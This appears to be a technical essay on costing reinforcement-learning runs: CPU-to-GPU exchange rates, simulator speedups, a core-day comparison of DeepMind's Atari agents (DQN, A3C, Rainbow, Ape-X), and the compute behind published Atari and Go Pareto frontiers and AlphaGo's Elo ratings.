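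| Where the games ran | Copies | Learning settings | Training frames per second | Frames to reach 18 | Minutes to reach 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 120 | Original | 4,300 | 5.5 million | 21.2 |
| CPU | 120 | Revised | 3,000 | 1.5 million | 8.4 |
| One GPU | 1,200 | Original | 10,500 | None reported | None reported |
| One GPU | 1,200 | Revised | 10,600 | 2.0 million | 3.1 |
| Four GPUs | 4,800 | Revised | 41,700 | 6.0 million | 2.4 |

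The revised settings update the network more often, use rewards from 20 steps of play instead of five, and correct for frames that an older version of the network produced. The time fell 6.8-fold, from 21.2 minutes in the slowest row to 3.1 minutes in the one-GPU result. With the games still on the CPU, the new settings cut the time to 8.4 minutes, a factor of 2.5. Moving the games to the GPU cut it by a further factor of 2.7. Someone who saw only the first and last times could easily credit the whole gain to the hardware or to the algorithm.

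Using four GPUs nearly quadrupled the frames per second but saved only 0.7 minutes, because the agent needed three times as many frames. The four-GPU run used 9.6 GPU-minutes instead of 3.1, and its GPUs were a faster model. The speedup also depends on the baseline. In NVIDIA's earlier announcement, *New Open Source GPU-Accelerated Atari Emulator for Reinforcement Learning Now Available*, the CPU version took 5 minutes to reach a score of 18 and CuLE on one GPU took 2 minutes 54 seconds, a speedup of only 1.7.

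### Newer simulators

Simulators from 2025 and 2026 give an even wider range of exchange rates. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the simulator for an online strategy game and measured the effects of software and hardware separately:

- On the same CPU with 64 threads, the new program ran 684,000 frames per second against 8,800 for the old one. Software alone made it 78 times as fast.
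- On one Nvidia H200 GPU, the new program ran 42.8 million frames per second, 63 times as many as on the CPU. For this simulator, one H200 is therefore worth about 4,000 CPU threads.

Comparing the old program on the CPU with the new one on the GPU gives a ratio of 4,900, but most of that comes from the change in program rather than the change in chip. These tests used random moves without a network or learning, so the ratio for a full training run would be lower.

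Delfosse and colleagues found that, when the agent learned from the screen, their rewritten Atari games produced about five times as many steps per second on one A100 as the best CPU emulators did on 128 cores. Part of this gain comes from doing less work per step, because the rewritten games don't imitate the console's chips, and they draw only the frames the agent needs, at reduced size. Treating one A100 as equivalent to about 640 cores would therefore overstate the GPU's advantage.

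Even a single program can have more than one exchange rate between CPUs and GPUs. *ReForge* (2026) describes a test on Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streaming video, in which only the simulator changed. Moving the simulator from the CPU to the GPU made training 2.5 times slower with 64 parallel copies but 4.5 times faster with 4,096. In the larger test, the CPU simulator had taken up 87.4% of the training time, so an instantaneous simulator could have made training at most about 8 times faster (1 ÷ 0.126). After the move, the simulator and the network updates each took about 44% of the time.

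Researchers often base the speedups they quote for new simulators on less careful comparisons. A training run in *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for care robots, took 20 minutes on a GPU, while an equivalent run in an older CPU simulator took 8.3 hours. *Assistax* describes this 25-fold gain as "indicative rather than controlled" because the two runs also used different training software.

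GPUs may not replace CPUs for all simulation. They work best on regular calculations, and *UniLab* (2026) argues that simulating robots as they touch and grip objects involves irregular ones. It proposes keeping the physics on CPUs and running the learning on a GPU. Analysts will therefore have to keep costing mixed runs for some time.

### How many CPU threads a GPU needs

A faster GPU is mostly wasted if the CPU cores can't keep up. Inci, Bolotin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Architectural Implications of Distributed Reinforcement Learning on CPU-GPU Systems*, using R2D2, a DeepMind algorithm descended from DQN, on Atari games. Their machine had an Nvidia V100 GPU with 80 multiprocessors (groups of arithmetic units) and a CPU that could run 40 threads at once. When they switched off half of the multiprocessors, training slowed by only 6%.

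That result shows a problem with estimating compute from chip time. Halving the GPU halves its peak speed, and the second run took 1.06 times as long. Assuming the same utilisation for both runs would therefore put the second run's compute at 0.5 × 1.06, or 53% of the first's, even though the agent did the same calculation in both.

Adding game-playing programs helped less once they filled the CPU. Going from 4 to 40 programs made training 5.8 times as fast, but going from 40 to 256 only doubled the speed again. Inci and colleagues recommend at least one CPU thread for each GPU multiprocessor. Their machine, an Nvidia DGX-1 with eight V100s, had only 40 threads, a sixteenth of the recommended number.

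The recommendation is based on one algorithm and an indirect test. The researchers couldn't add CPU threads, so they shrank the GPU instead. The best ratio also depends on the network, because an agent with a larger network needs fewer CPU threads per GPU. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues switched from the standard network to the largest one on the Titan X machine, GPU use rose from 56% to 90% and CPU use fell from 32% to 17%.

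### Running every algorithm on the same machine

Researchers can avoid exchange rates by running all the algorithms on identical hardware and comparing times, as contests in training language models also do. Stooke and Abbeel ran several on a DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs and 40 CPU cores. These are the hours that five of them took to process 200 million Atari frames:

| Algorithm | One GPU, 5 cores | Eight GPUs, 40 cores | GPU-hours on eight GPUs |
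|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (A3C with synchronised updates) | 3.8 | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| PPO (also learns only from recent play) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| DQN | 8.3 | 2.6 | 20.8 |
| Categorical DQN (predicts a range of outcomes) | 10.7 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Rainbow (DQN with several improvements) | 14.1 | 6.4 | 51.2 |

The ranking of algorithms by speed depends on the number of GPUs. DQN was faster than Categorical DQN on one GPU but slower on eight, because Categorical DQN could learn from larger batches, which are easier to divide between GPUs. Rainbow used 3.6 times as many GPU-hours on eight GPUs as on one. These measurements are for a fixed number of frames, so finding the most efficient algorithm also requires knowing the score each one reached.

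Engineering can also shorten training without changing the underlying algorithms. The reference time for DQN and Rainbow was ten days per game. Stooke and Abbeel cut it to 8 and 14 hours, respectively, on one GPU by running many games in parallel and using larger batches. On a plot of GPU-days, the speedup for Rainbow would look like a 17-fold algorithmic gain.

The main drawback of same-hardware tests is their cost. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated what it took to evaluate Rainbow on the full Atari set, assuming five days per game on a P100 and the customary five runs:

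57 games × 5 runs × 5 days × 24 hours = 34,200 GPU-hours

This estimate, reconstructed from typical figures, comes to nearly four years on one GPU for one algorithm. It excludes the runs needed to tune Rainbow's settings, and it would double at the ten days per game that Dalton and Frosio list. At the time, a P100 cost about $6,000, or roughly 20 months of the average South American minimum wage.

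Newer programs take much less time to test. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) reports training an improved version of Rainbow on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. At that speed, five runs on each of 57 games would take at most 3,420 hours, a tenth of the original estimate. Running the same algorithm on two GPUs can also give a conversion rate between their hours. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports that one run took 7.5 hours on an RTX 3090 and 10 hours on a 2080 Ti, so for that program an hour on the 3090 equals 1.33 hours on the 2080 Ti.

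Smaller games take even less compute. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow experiments on four simple control tasks, which each took under two hours on a CPU, and on five miniature Atari games, which took 12 to 14 hours on a P100. Combining all of Rainbow's improvements again worked best overall. But predicting a range of outcomes, which had helped on Atari, sometimes hurt performance when they added only that to DQN. Small tests are therefore useful for checking broad conclusions, but measuring how much compute an algorithm needs on Atari still requires Atari runs.

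Even on identical hardware, a comparison of algorithms can be unfair because one may have a better-written program. *RL-X* (Bohlinger and Dorer, 2023) compared different programs for the same algorithms on one desktop PC. Its fastest program for an algorithm called SAC used the GPU and trained a simulated humanoid 4.5 times as fast as a popular library running on the CPU, with similar learning curves. On a robot-football simulator whose steps took 25 times as long, all the *RL-X* programs for another algorithm, PPO, were only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as the library, because the simulator was the bottleneck. In several tests with small batches, training was slower with the GPU than with the CPU alone.

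Old programs may also stop working. Delfosse and colleagues tried to include CuLE in their 2026 comparison but couldn't get it to run on modern hardware, because it depends on outdated versions of Nvidia's software and PyTorch. Comparing an older agent on the same hardware may therefore require rewriting its code, which again raises the problem of unequal programs.

### What a paper needs to report

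Most readers will never rerun an agent, so they depend on what its developers publish. To cost a run, they need:

- **Hardware:** the model and number of CPUs and GPUs, and whether "cores" means physical cores or threads. Inci and colleagues' CPU had 20 cores and 40 threads, so confusing the two would change the core-days twofold. A paper that lists only "1 GPU" leaves out the cost of running the games.
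- **Time:** the hours per run and the number of runs, with scores at several points so that readers can find the cost of reaching any given score.
- **Frames:** the total, and whether it counts every frame or only those that the agent sees. Atari agents usually see one frame in four, so 100 million steps in Delfosse and colleagues' tests are 400 million frames.
- **Network:** its layers, the batch size, and the number of updates and of actions chosen. Readers can then count the floating-point operations for both playing and learning.
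- **Speed and load:** frames and updates per second, the number of parallel games, where the games ran, and how busy the CPUs and GPUs were.
- **Other runs:** the compute spent on tuning, failures and development.

Development and tuning can use more compute than the published runs. Delfosse and colleagues list about 235 GPU-hours for the experiments in their paper, but estimate about 500 for the whole project. The published A3C learning curves average the best five of 50 runs, each with a different learning rate, so the search behind each curve used 50 times as much compute as a single run.

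Separate totals for core-days and GPU-days are more useful than a single combined figure, because readers can apply their own conversion rate and see whether the comparison changes.

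## A worked comparison of Atari agents

DeepMind published the Atari agents DQN, Gorila, A3C, Rainbow and Ape-X between 2015 and 2018. They make a good worked example because they came from one laboratory and played largely the same games on very different hardware, although later agents have outperformed all five. Plotting them on one graph requires each agent's run length and score, and an exchange rate between types of hardware. Published accounts differ on the run lengths and scores, and the exchange rate depends on the workload.

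### How the five agents work

- DQN's network estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores its last million steps of play and trains on random samples of them.
- Gorila is DQN spread over many machines. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 100 processes that each played a copy of the game and computed changes to the network. Another 31 servers applied the changes.
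- A3C does without stored experience. In the version that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested, 16 CPU threads each play their own copy of the game and update a shared network from their latest few actions.
- Rainbow adds six existing improvements to DQN. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, removed them one at a time and found that two mattered most: replaying surprising steps more often, and learning from several steps of reward at once.
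- Ape-X separates playing from learning. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, had 360 CPU cores play the game, each with a different amount of random exploration, while one GPU trained the network mainly on the most surprising steps. Ape-X uses some of Rainbow's improvements but not all.

### Hardware, days and frames

| Agent | Hardware for one game | Days | Frames |
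|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 GPU | 7 to 14, depending on the account | 200 million |
| Gorila | 100 playing and learning processes, 31 servers | 4 to 6 | Not listed |
| A3C | 16 CPU cores | 4 | About 1.3 billion (estimate) |
| Rainbow | 1 GPU | 10 | 200 million |
| Ape-X | 376 CPU cores and 1 GPU | 5 | 22.8 billion |

DeepMind's papers report different training times for DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports about a week for 200 million frames on one GPU. Mnih and colleagues report eight days, Horgan and colleagues 9.5, and Nair and colleagues 12 to 14. Hessel and colleagues, who retrained DQN themselves, needed about ten days. These figures could all be accurate, since the GPUs and software may have differed.

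Dalton and Frosio also list 9.5 days in their table of resources, but they took most of the table from Horgan and colleagues, so the figure is not independent evidence. They also changed the entry for Gorila when copying it. Horgan and colleagues called Gorila's resources unknown and noted that it used more than 100 CPUs with varying numbers of cores. Dalton and Frosio list "> 100 cores", which could be far too low.

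Both tables leave A3C's frames blank. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C's published one-day results used 320 million frames. At that rate, four days would take about 1.3 billion. Dalton and Frosio list A3C at 2,000 frames per second, which would give about 690 million over four days.

The entries for DQN and Rainbow also leave out the CPU cores that ran the game. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below leave them out too, which slightly understates the compute both agents used.

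### Scores under two protocols

Researchers tested these agents with both no-op starts, where the agent first does nothing for a few moves, and human starts, where it takes over from a position an expert player reached. The emulator has no randomness of its own, so an agent can do well from a familiar start by memorising a sequence of moves, but human starts make this harder.

| Agent | Games | No-op mean | No-op median | Human-starts mean | Human-starts median |
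|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 241% | 93.5% | 122% | 47.5% |
| DQN | 57 | 228% | 79% | 220% | 68.5% |
| Gorila | 49 | 495% | 96% | 215% or 259% | 71% or 78% |
| A3C after 1 day | 57 | – | – | 344% | 68% |
| A3C after 4 days | 57 | – | – | 497% | 117% |
| Rainbow | 57 | – | 223% | – | 153% |
| Ape-X | 57 | – | 434% | – | 358% |

A dash means the agent's developers did not publish that summary. Atlantis, one of the games that led Hessel and colleagues to prefer the median, adds about 120 percentage points to A3C's mean of 497%.

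The choice of protocol changes how much Gorila appears to improve on DQN. On the same 49 games, Gorila's median is 1.5 to 1.6 times DQN's with human starts, but with no-op starts it is only 96%, against 93.5% for DQN. No-op tests also differ in how long they let the agent play. Nair and colleagues stopped after five minutes of game time, while Hessel and colleagues allowed 30. Hessel and colleagues also tested the best network from the whole run, while Mnih and colleagues tested the last one, which puts their agent, A3C, at a disadvantage.

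DQN has two rows because Mnih and colleagues present their comparison as covering 57 games, but their DQN and Gorila figures cover only 49. DQN's scores on all 57 come from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015), which also gives different results for some of the original 49. In Atlantis, for example, it lists 279,987 points with no-op starts instead of 85,950.

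The published raw scores allow a fairer comparison of A3C with two earlier agents, DQN and Gorila. On the 49 shared games, using Nair and colleagues' random and human reference scores, A3C's median after four days is about 126%, higher than its published 117%. DQN's median is 47.5%, and Gorila's is 71% or 78%.

Gorila's two human-starts results differ because of a single game. In Video Pinball, the human reference of 15,641 points is lower than the 20,452 points from random play, which makes the denominator of the human-normalised score negative. Gorila scored 112,093, more than five times as much as random play, and its normalised score is

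(112,093 − 20,452) ÷ (15,641 − 20,452) ≈ −1,905%

Including this value gives the mean of 215% and median of 71% that Mnih and colleagues report. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a mean of 259% and a median of 78%. Leaving the game out gives their mean, and counting it as a high score gives their median.

With no-op starts, the human reference for Video Pinball is only 1,041 points above random play, so Gorila's score on that game becomes +13,577%. This one game accounts for more than half of Gorila's no-op mean of 495%. Without it, Gorila's mean is about 222% and DQN's is about 193%.

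### From days to core-days

In the formula for mixed runs, core-days = days × (cores + r × GPUs), r is the exchange rate. A3C used no GPU, so its four days on 16 cores come to 64 core-days whatever r is. DQN's run comes to 8r or 9.5r core-days, depending on which run length is right. The two agents cost the same when

- 8r = 64, so r = 8, for an eight-day run
- 9.5r = 64, so r ≈ 6.7, for a 9.5-day run.

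A3C's full run takes less compute than DQN's only if r is above these values. At r = 5, the rate Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used between GPUs and CPUs, DQN takes less, with 40 or 47.5 core-days against A3C's 64. At r = 50, close to the rates implied by Babaeizadeh and colleagues' tests with A3C's standard network, DQN takes six to seven times as much compute as A3C.

| Agent | Core-days | At r = 5 | At r = 50 |
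|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 8 days | 8r | 40 | 400 |
| DQN, 9.5 days | 9.5r | 47.5 | 475 |
| Gorila, 4 days | At least 524 | At least 524 | At least 524 |
| A3C, 1 day | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A3C, 4 days | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Rainbow | 10r | 50 | 500 |
| Ape-X | 1,880 + 5r | 1,905 | 2,130 |

Gorila's figure assumes one core for each of its 131 processes. A run of six days would raise the minimum to 786.

Run length alone can reverse the order of DQN and A3C at r = 5. DQN's total exceeds A3C's 64 core-days if its run took more than 12.8 days, and Nair and colleagues give 12 to 14 days. Counting the missing CPU cores could also reverse the order. If DQN used two cores to run the game for 9.5 days, its total would be 9.5 × (2 + 5) = 66.5 core-days.

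The total compute A3C needs depends on how many cores share the work. Mnih and colleagues found that 16 threads reached a fixed score 12.5 times as fast as one thread, averaged over seven games. A single thread would therefore have needed about 22% fewer core-days, but it would have taken weeks longer. With one-step Q-learning, a simpler algorithm in the same paper, 16 threads were 24 times as fast as one, so using more threads reduced the total compute.

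### Comparing at the same score

The totals above are for full runs, but A3C finished with a much higher score than DQN. Mnih and colleagues also tested A3C after one day, or 16 core-days, which allows a comparison at a similar score. Its human-starts median was then 68.2%, almost the same as DQN's 68.5% on 57 games. On the 49 shared games, the raw scores give A3C about 76% after one day, compared with 47.5% for DQN.

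A3C therefore needs less compute than DQN to reach DQN's final score whenever r is above 2 (16 ÷ 8), or above about 1.7 for the longer DQN run. At r = 5, it needs 34% to 40% as much. DQN may have reached its final score before its run ended, but at r = 5 it would have had to do so within 3.2 days to match A3C.

The choice between mean and median can also decide which agent is more efficient. Dueling Double DQN, an improved DQN that trained for eight days on a GPU, had a human-starts mean of 343.8% and a median of 117.1%. A3C matched the mean after one day, with 344.1%, but took four days to come close to the median, with 116.6%. At r = 5, Dueling Double DQN cost 40 core-days:

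| Score to match | A3C's cost | Dueling Double DQN's cost | More efficient at r = 5 | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of about 344% | 16 core-days | 8r | A3C, by a factor of 2.5 | 2 |
| Median of about 117% | 64 core-days | 8r | Dueling Double DQN, by a factor of 1.6 | 8 |

Even when compute is ignored, the ranking of agents can depend on the summary statistic. A version of A3C with a memory for earlier screens had a higher mean score than the ordinary version (623% against 497%) but a slightly lower median (112.6% against 116.6%). Both trained for four days on CPU. Mnih and colleagues based their claim of a new state of the art on the mean, but an older agent called Prioritized DQN had a higher median than either version, at 127.6%.

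### Ape-X and Rainbow

Ape-X ran for half as long as Rainbow, but on many more processors. The ratio of their compute is

Ape-X ÷ Rainbow = 5 × (376 + r) ÷ 10r = (376 + r) ÷ 2r

Ape-X used 38 times as much compute as Rainbow at r = 5 and about 4.3 times as much at r = 50. The ratio falls because a higher r multiplies Rainbow's compute but barely changes Ape-X's.

Ape-X's median score was 1.9 times Rainbow's with no-op starts (434% against 223%) and 2.3 times with human starts (358% against 153%). Ape-X was more efficient than Rainbow if it reached Rainbow's final score of 223% with less compute than Rainbow's full run, which means within about 3 hours at r = 5, or about 28 hours at r = 50.

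The extra CPU cores did contribute to Ape-X's performance. Horgan and colleagues trained it for 35 hours on six games, using between 8 and 256 cores to play. Scores rose consistently with the number of cores, although the GPU made the same number of updates in each run. They also tried 32 cores with eight copies of every step in memory. This refreshed the memory as quickly as 256 cores would, but the scores were lower. They concluded that Ape-X benefited from more varied experience, which helped it explore and avoid overfitting. Some of its advantage over Rainbow therefore came from more play rather than a better learning rule.

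### Counting network passes

Counting how often each agent passed an input through its network gives a rough comparison that doesn't need an exchange rate. Training on an example counts as about three passes. DQN needs one more pass per example to estimate the value of the next position, and Rainbow and Ape-X need two more.

DQN and Rainbow each took 50 million actions, one for every four frames. Under their settings, each agent updates after every fourth action, using 32 stored steps as training examples, for a total of 12.5 million updates and 400 million examples. Ape-X's GPU processed about 9,700 examples per second for five days, or about 4.2 billion in total.

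| Agent | Actions chosen | Examples | Passes per example | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 320 million | 320 million | 3 | 1.3 billion |
| DQN | 50 million | 400 million | 4 | 1.7 billion |
| Rainbow | 50 million | 400 million | 5 | 2.1 billion |
| Ape-X | 5.7 billion | 4.2 billion | 5 | 26.7 billion |

By this count, A3C's full run took slightly less arithmetic than DQN's, and Ape-X's took about 13 times as much as Rainbow's. That ratio corresponds to an exchange rate of about 15, which is between the two rates used above.

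The count is approximate. It uses the higher estimate of A3C's frames, and it treats the networks as equal in size, although Rainbow's and Ape-X's are somewhat larger than the other two. It also leaves out the emulator, which ran 114 times as many frames for Ape-X as for Rainbow.

### Comparisons that hold at any reasonable exchange rate

For Atari networks of this size, a reasonable range for r is about 5 to 50. The rate of about 700 in Babaeizadeh and colleagues' tests came from a far larger network.

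| Comparison | Which used less compute | Same answer from r = 5 to r = 50? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and A3C, full runs | A3C if r is above 6.7 to 8 | No |
| DQN's full run and A3C's first day | A3C if r is above 2 | Yes |
| Gorila and A3C, full runs | A3C at any r | Yes |
| DQN and Rainbow, at DQN's final score | Rainbow at any r | Yes |
| A3C and Rainbow, full runs | Rainbow if r is below 6.4 | No |
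| A3C and Ape-X, full runs | A3C at any r | Yes |
| Rainbow and Ape-X, full runs | Rainbow if r is below 376 | Yes |

A3C's advantage over Gorila does not depend on r because both ran on CPUs. Even if each Gorila process used only one core, Gorila used at least eight times as much compute as A3C, and it scored lower on both the mean and the median. Gorila's main achievement was saving time. It passed DQN's best human-starts score on 30 of the 49 games within a day, while DQN had taken 12 to 14 days.

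The exchange rate also cancels out between DQN and Rainbow, since each used one GPU. Hessel and colleagues deliberately kept the hardware the same because they considered it difficult to relate results from very different machines. They found that Rainbow matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames, in under ten hours. DQN's full run took 200 million frames, so Rainbow was about 29 times as sample-efficient and at least 24 times as compute-efficient. The true gains are smaller if DQN reached its final score well before the end of its run, but this is still the clearest evidence of algorithmic progress among the five agents.

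It is uncertain whether Rainbow or A3C is more efficient, even at equal scores. Rainbow had passed the best final score of every older agent in its comparison, including A3C, after 44 million frames, or about 2.2 days. It therefore needed at most 2.2r core-days to pass A3C, which is less than A3C's 64 core-days if r is below 29. At r = 5, Rainbow is at least 5.8 times as efficient as A3C at that score. At r = 50, A3C could be more efficient.

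Ape-X used 30 times as much compute as A3C at r = 5 and 33 times as much at r = 50. Its median score with human starts was about three times A3C's.

Even an accurate conversion between types of hardware can't make a comparison fair if the published run leaves out much of the computation. UNREAL, another DeepMind agent, reached a human-starts median of 250% on 16 cores with 250 million frames, according to Horgan and colleagues. Those figures would make it look far more efficient than A3C, but they leave out the computation its developers used to tune its settings separately for each game.

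## Reading the graph without being misled

Counting a GPU as five CPU cores, and taking median scores from human starts, DeepMind's Atari agents give these points on a score-per-compute graph:

| Run | Core-days | Median score | Percentage points per core-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, 1 day | 16 | 68.2% | 4.3 |
| DQN, 8 days | 40 | 68.5% | 1.7 |
| Rainbow | 50 | 153% | 3.1 |
| A3C, 4 days | 64 | 116.6% | 1.8 |
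| Ape-X | 1,905 | 358% | 0.19 |

### Up, across and along the frontier

Reading the graph vertically means fixing the compute and comparing scores. A researcher with 64 core-days would get 117% from A3C, or 153% from Rainbow with 14 core-days left over. This reading is suited to choosing a method for a given amount of compute.

Reading the graph horizontally means fixing a score and comparing the compute each algorithm needed to reach it. Rainbow, for example, passed A3C's final score after about 11 core-days, while A3C took 64 to reach it. Estimates of algorithmic progress rely on this comparison.

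The Pareto frontier shows which systems are worth considering at any given compute budget. Here it includes every point except A3C's four-day run, which Rainbow beats on both axes. DQN used 2.5 times as much compute as A3C's one-day run, and it is on the frontier only because its median score is 0.3 percentage points higher. Repeating the training could easily reverse a gap that small.

Plotting whole learning curves instead of finished runs changes the frontier much more. Rainbow's curve is above 117% at 11 core-days, so DQN and both A3C points drop off the frontier, and only Rainbow and Ape-X remain. A method can look efficient on a graph of finished runs just because the graph omits the early part of a better method's learning curve.

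### Why score divided by compute is a poor summary

In the last column of the table, A3C's one-day run ranks first and Ape-X ranks last. A3C also appears less than half as efficient after four days as after one, although the program is the same. The ratio fell because the extra three days added 48 percentage points, fewer than the first day did.

Returns to compute nearly always diminish like this. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, the ratio of score to compute falls almost tenfold each time, so the smallest run has the highest ratio. In the extreme case, an agent that always presses the same button needs no training compute, so any score above zero gives it an infinite ratio.

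Division makes sense for quantities that add up, such as frames per second. Five machines produce five times as many frames as one, but five agents that each score 70% are not equivalent to one that scores 350%. Someone who needs 350% has to compare the systems that reach it, and in this table only Ape-X does.

### The Atari frontier of 2018

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew Pareto frontiers for Atari and Go in 2018, and later revised the paper as *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*. Both versions put three kinds of Atari system on the frontier:

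- REACTOR, a DeepMind agent from 2017 that trains on CPUs, in several variants.
- An agent trained by evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a network's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that raise the score.
- "Best Linear", a simple method from 2012 that estimates future reward as a weighted sum of features of the screen.

Many of the compute values were rough estimates. In the revised version's table, 19 of the 33 entries have the same value of 40 CPU-days, converted from eight days on one GPU.

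The table also has a more serious problem. For runs that used several CPUs, it lists the number of days without multiplying by the number of CPUs. The evolution-strategies run, for example, appears as one hour on one CPU, or 0.04 CPU-days. But it used a billion frames, which would take the original Atari emulator about 46 hours on one core even at its top speed. Its developers had in fact divided the work among 720 CPUs. Multiplying by the number of CPUs gives very different totals:

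| Run | CPU-days listed | CPUs | CPU-days after multiplying | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, 1 hour | 0.04 | 720 | 30 | 40% |
| A3C, 1 day | 1 | 16 | 16 | 79% |
| REACTOR, 2 days | 2 | 11 | 22 | 154% |
| REACTOR, 4 days | 4 | 11 | 44 | 186% |
| Best Linear | 17 | 1 | 17 | 14% |

The A3C and REACTOR scores were measured from human starts, and the evolution-strategies score was measured from no-op starts. A3C's 79% is higher than the 68% that Mnih and colleagues published.

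With the corrected totals, A3C's one-day run and the two REACTOR runs form the frontier, and evolution strategies and Best Linear drop off. Best Linear doesn't belong on the frontier even with the listed totals, because evolution strategies has a higher score and a lower listed compute total. Best Linear would be on a frontier of score against frames of play, since it has the fewest training frames in the table.

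### When a straight line can join two points

A line between two points on a frontier implies that someone could build a system anywhere along it. Atari agents usually train separately on each game, so a researcher could use agent A for half the games and agent B for the rest. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that both the compute and the average score would then be halfway between the two agents':

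compute = ½ × compute of A + ½ × compute of B

score = ½ × score of A + ½ × score of B

This probably explains why A3C's one-day run is missing from the published frontier. On the listed values, running evolution strategies on 51% of the games and the two-day REACTOR on 49% would take one CPU-day, the same as A3C. The straight line puts that mixture at 96%, above A3C's 79%.

The rule works for means, but the table lists medians. Suppose evolution strategies scored 40% on every game and REACTOR scored 154%. If they split 57 games between them, the median would stay at 40% until REACTOR played 29 of them, then jump to 154%, so no mixture would have a median in between. The rule also fails for an agent that learns all the games with one network, because there is no separate training run for each game.

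Go is a single game, so a mixture of programs A and B would have to choose one at random before each match. Training both would use the full training compute of A plus that of B. The frontier should therefore run in steps, staying flat until the budget is enough to train the next system and then rising vertically.

On a logarithmic compute axis, a straight line between two agents misstates the compute used by a mixture of them. An equal mixture of a 1-core-day agent and a 100-core-day agent uses an average of 50.5 core-days, but the midpoint of the line is at 10. For a single method, plotting results from intermediate training times avoids the problem.

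### Why the Go frontier changed

For Go, the first version of the paper put AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero on the frontier. The revised version replaced AlphaGo Lee with AlphaGo Master. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared four versions of AlphaGo at five seconds per move. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games:

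| Program | Known for | Main hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating leading professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning without human games | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero has the highest rating, so another AlphaGo system can share the frontier with it only by using less compute. The first version of the paper must therefore have counted less compute for Lee than for Zero, and at least as much for Master as for Zero. The revised version counted less for Master than for Zero, and at least as much for Lee as for Zero.

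Neither version of the paper explains why Lee and Master swapped places. The hardware used during play can't account for it, since Lee used 12 times as many TPUs as Master or Zero. The difference must come from training compute, which both versions added to the compute used in play. DeepMind's papers gave only partial compute figures for Lee and Master.

The most likely reason for Lee's removal is the way compute was counted. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* leaves out the compute used to generate self-play games because some of DeepMind's papers did not report it clearly, though it acknowledges that these games took most of the computation behind Master and Zero. This omission makes both programs appear to have used little compute compared with Lee, but it does not explain why Master ended up below Zero.

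The missing part is enormous. Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020) lists 64 GPU workers for training the network, which makes 2,560 GPU-days. In an earlier three-day run, each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds. Assuming 200 moves per game and the same speed, the games took

29 × 10⁶ × 200 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 27,000 machine-days.

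If each machine had four TPUs, as in the matches, self-play used about 107,000 TPU-days. That is 42 times the compute used to train the network even if a TPU counts as only one GPU, and about 500 times at the paper's rate of 12 GPUs per TPU. The published Go frontier therefore compares programs by only a small fraction of the compute used to create them.

Okun, reporting from the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, wrote that Master trained on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against themselves. An analyst who included self-play would also have to decide whether to count the compute for those games toward Master, toward the earlier versions, or partly toward each.

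A frontier also leaves out qualities that its axes don't measure, such as generality. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, was not on the frontier in either version of the paper, although Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered it a breakthrough because it could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### Elo and AlphaGo's hardware

A difference in Elo ratings gives the odds that one player beats another:

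odds of A beating B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction. Dividing a rating by compute is meaningless because the result depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

DeepMind tested the 2015 AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, allowing two seconds per move:

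| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) used these tests to question how much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from its algorithm. He argued that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. The version with 280 GPUs used far more hardware than any earlier Go program he could find. He concluded that AlphaGo had probably improved on earlier programs at equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

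The day before the first game against Lee Sedol, Brundage also plotted Elo against the number of GPUs and extended the trend to the equivalent of five minutes per move, or 150 times as much calculation. The extended trend put AlphaGo at roughly Lee Sedol's level, around 3,500. He noted that the projection assumed extra hardware would improve play as much at higher levels of skill.

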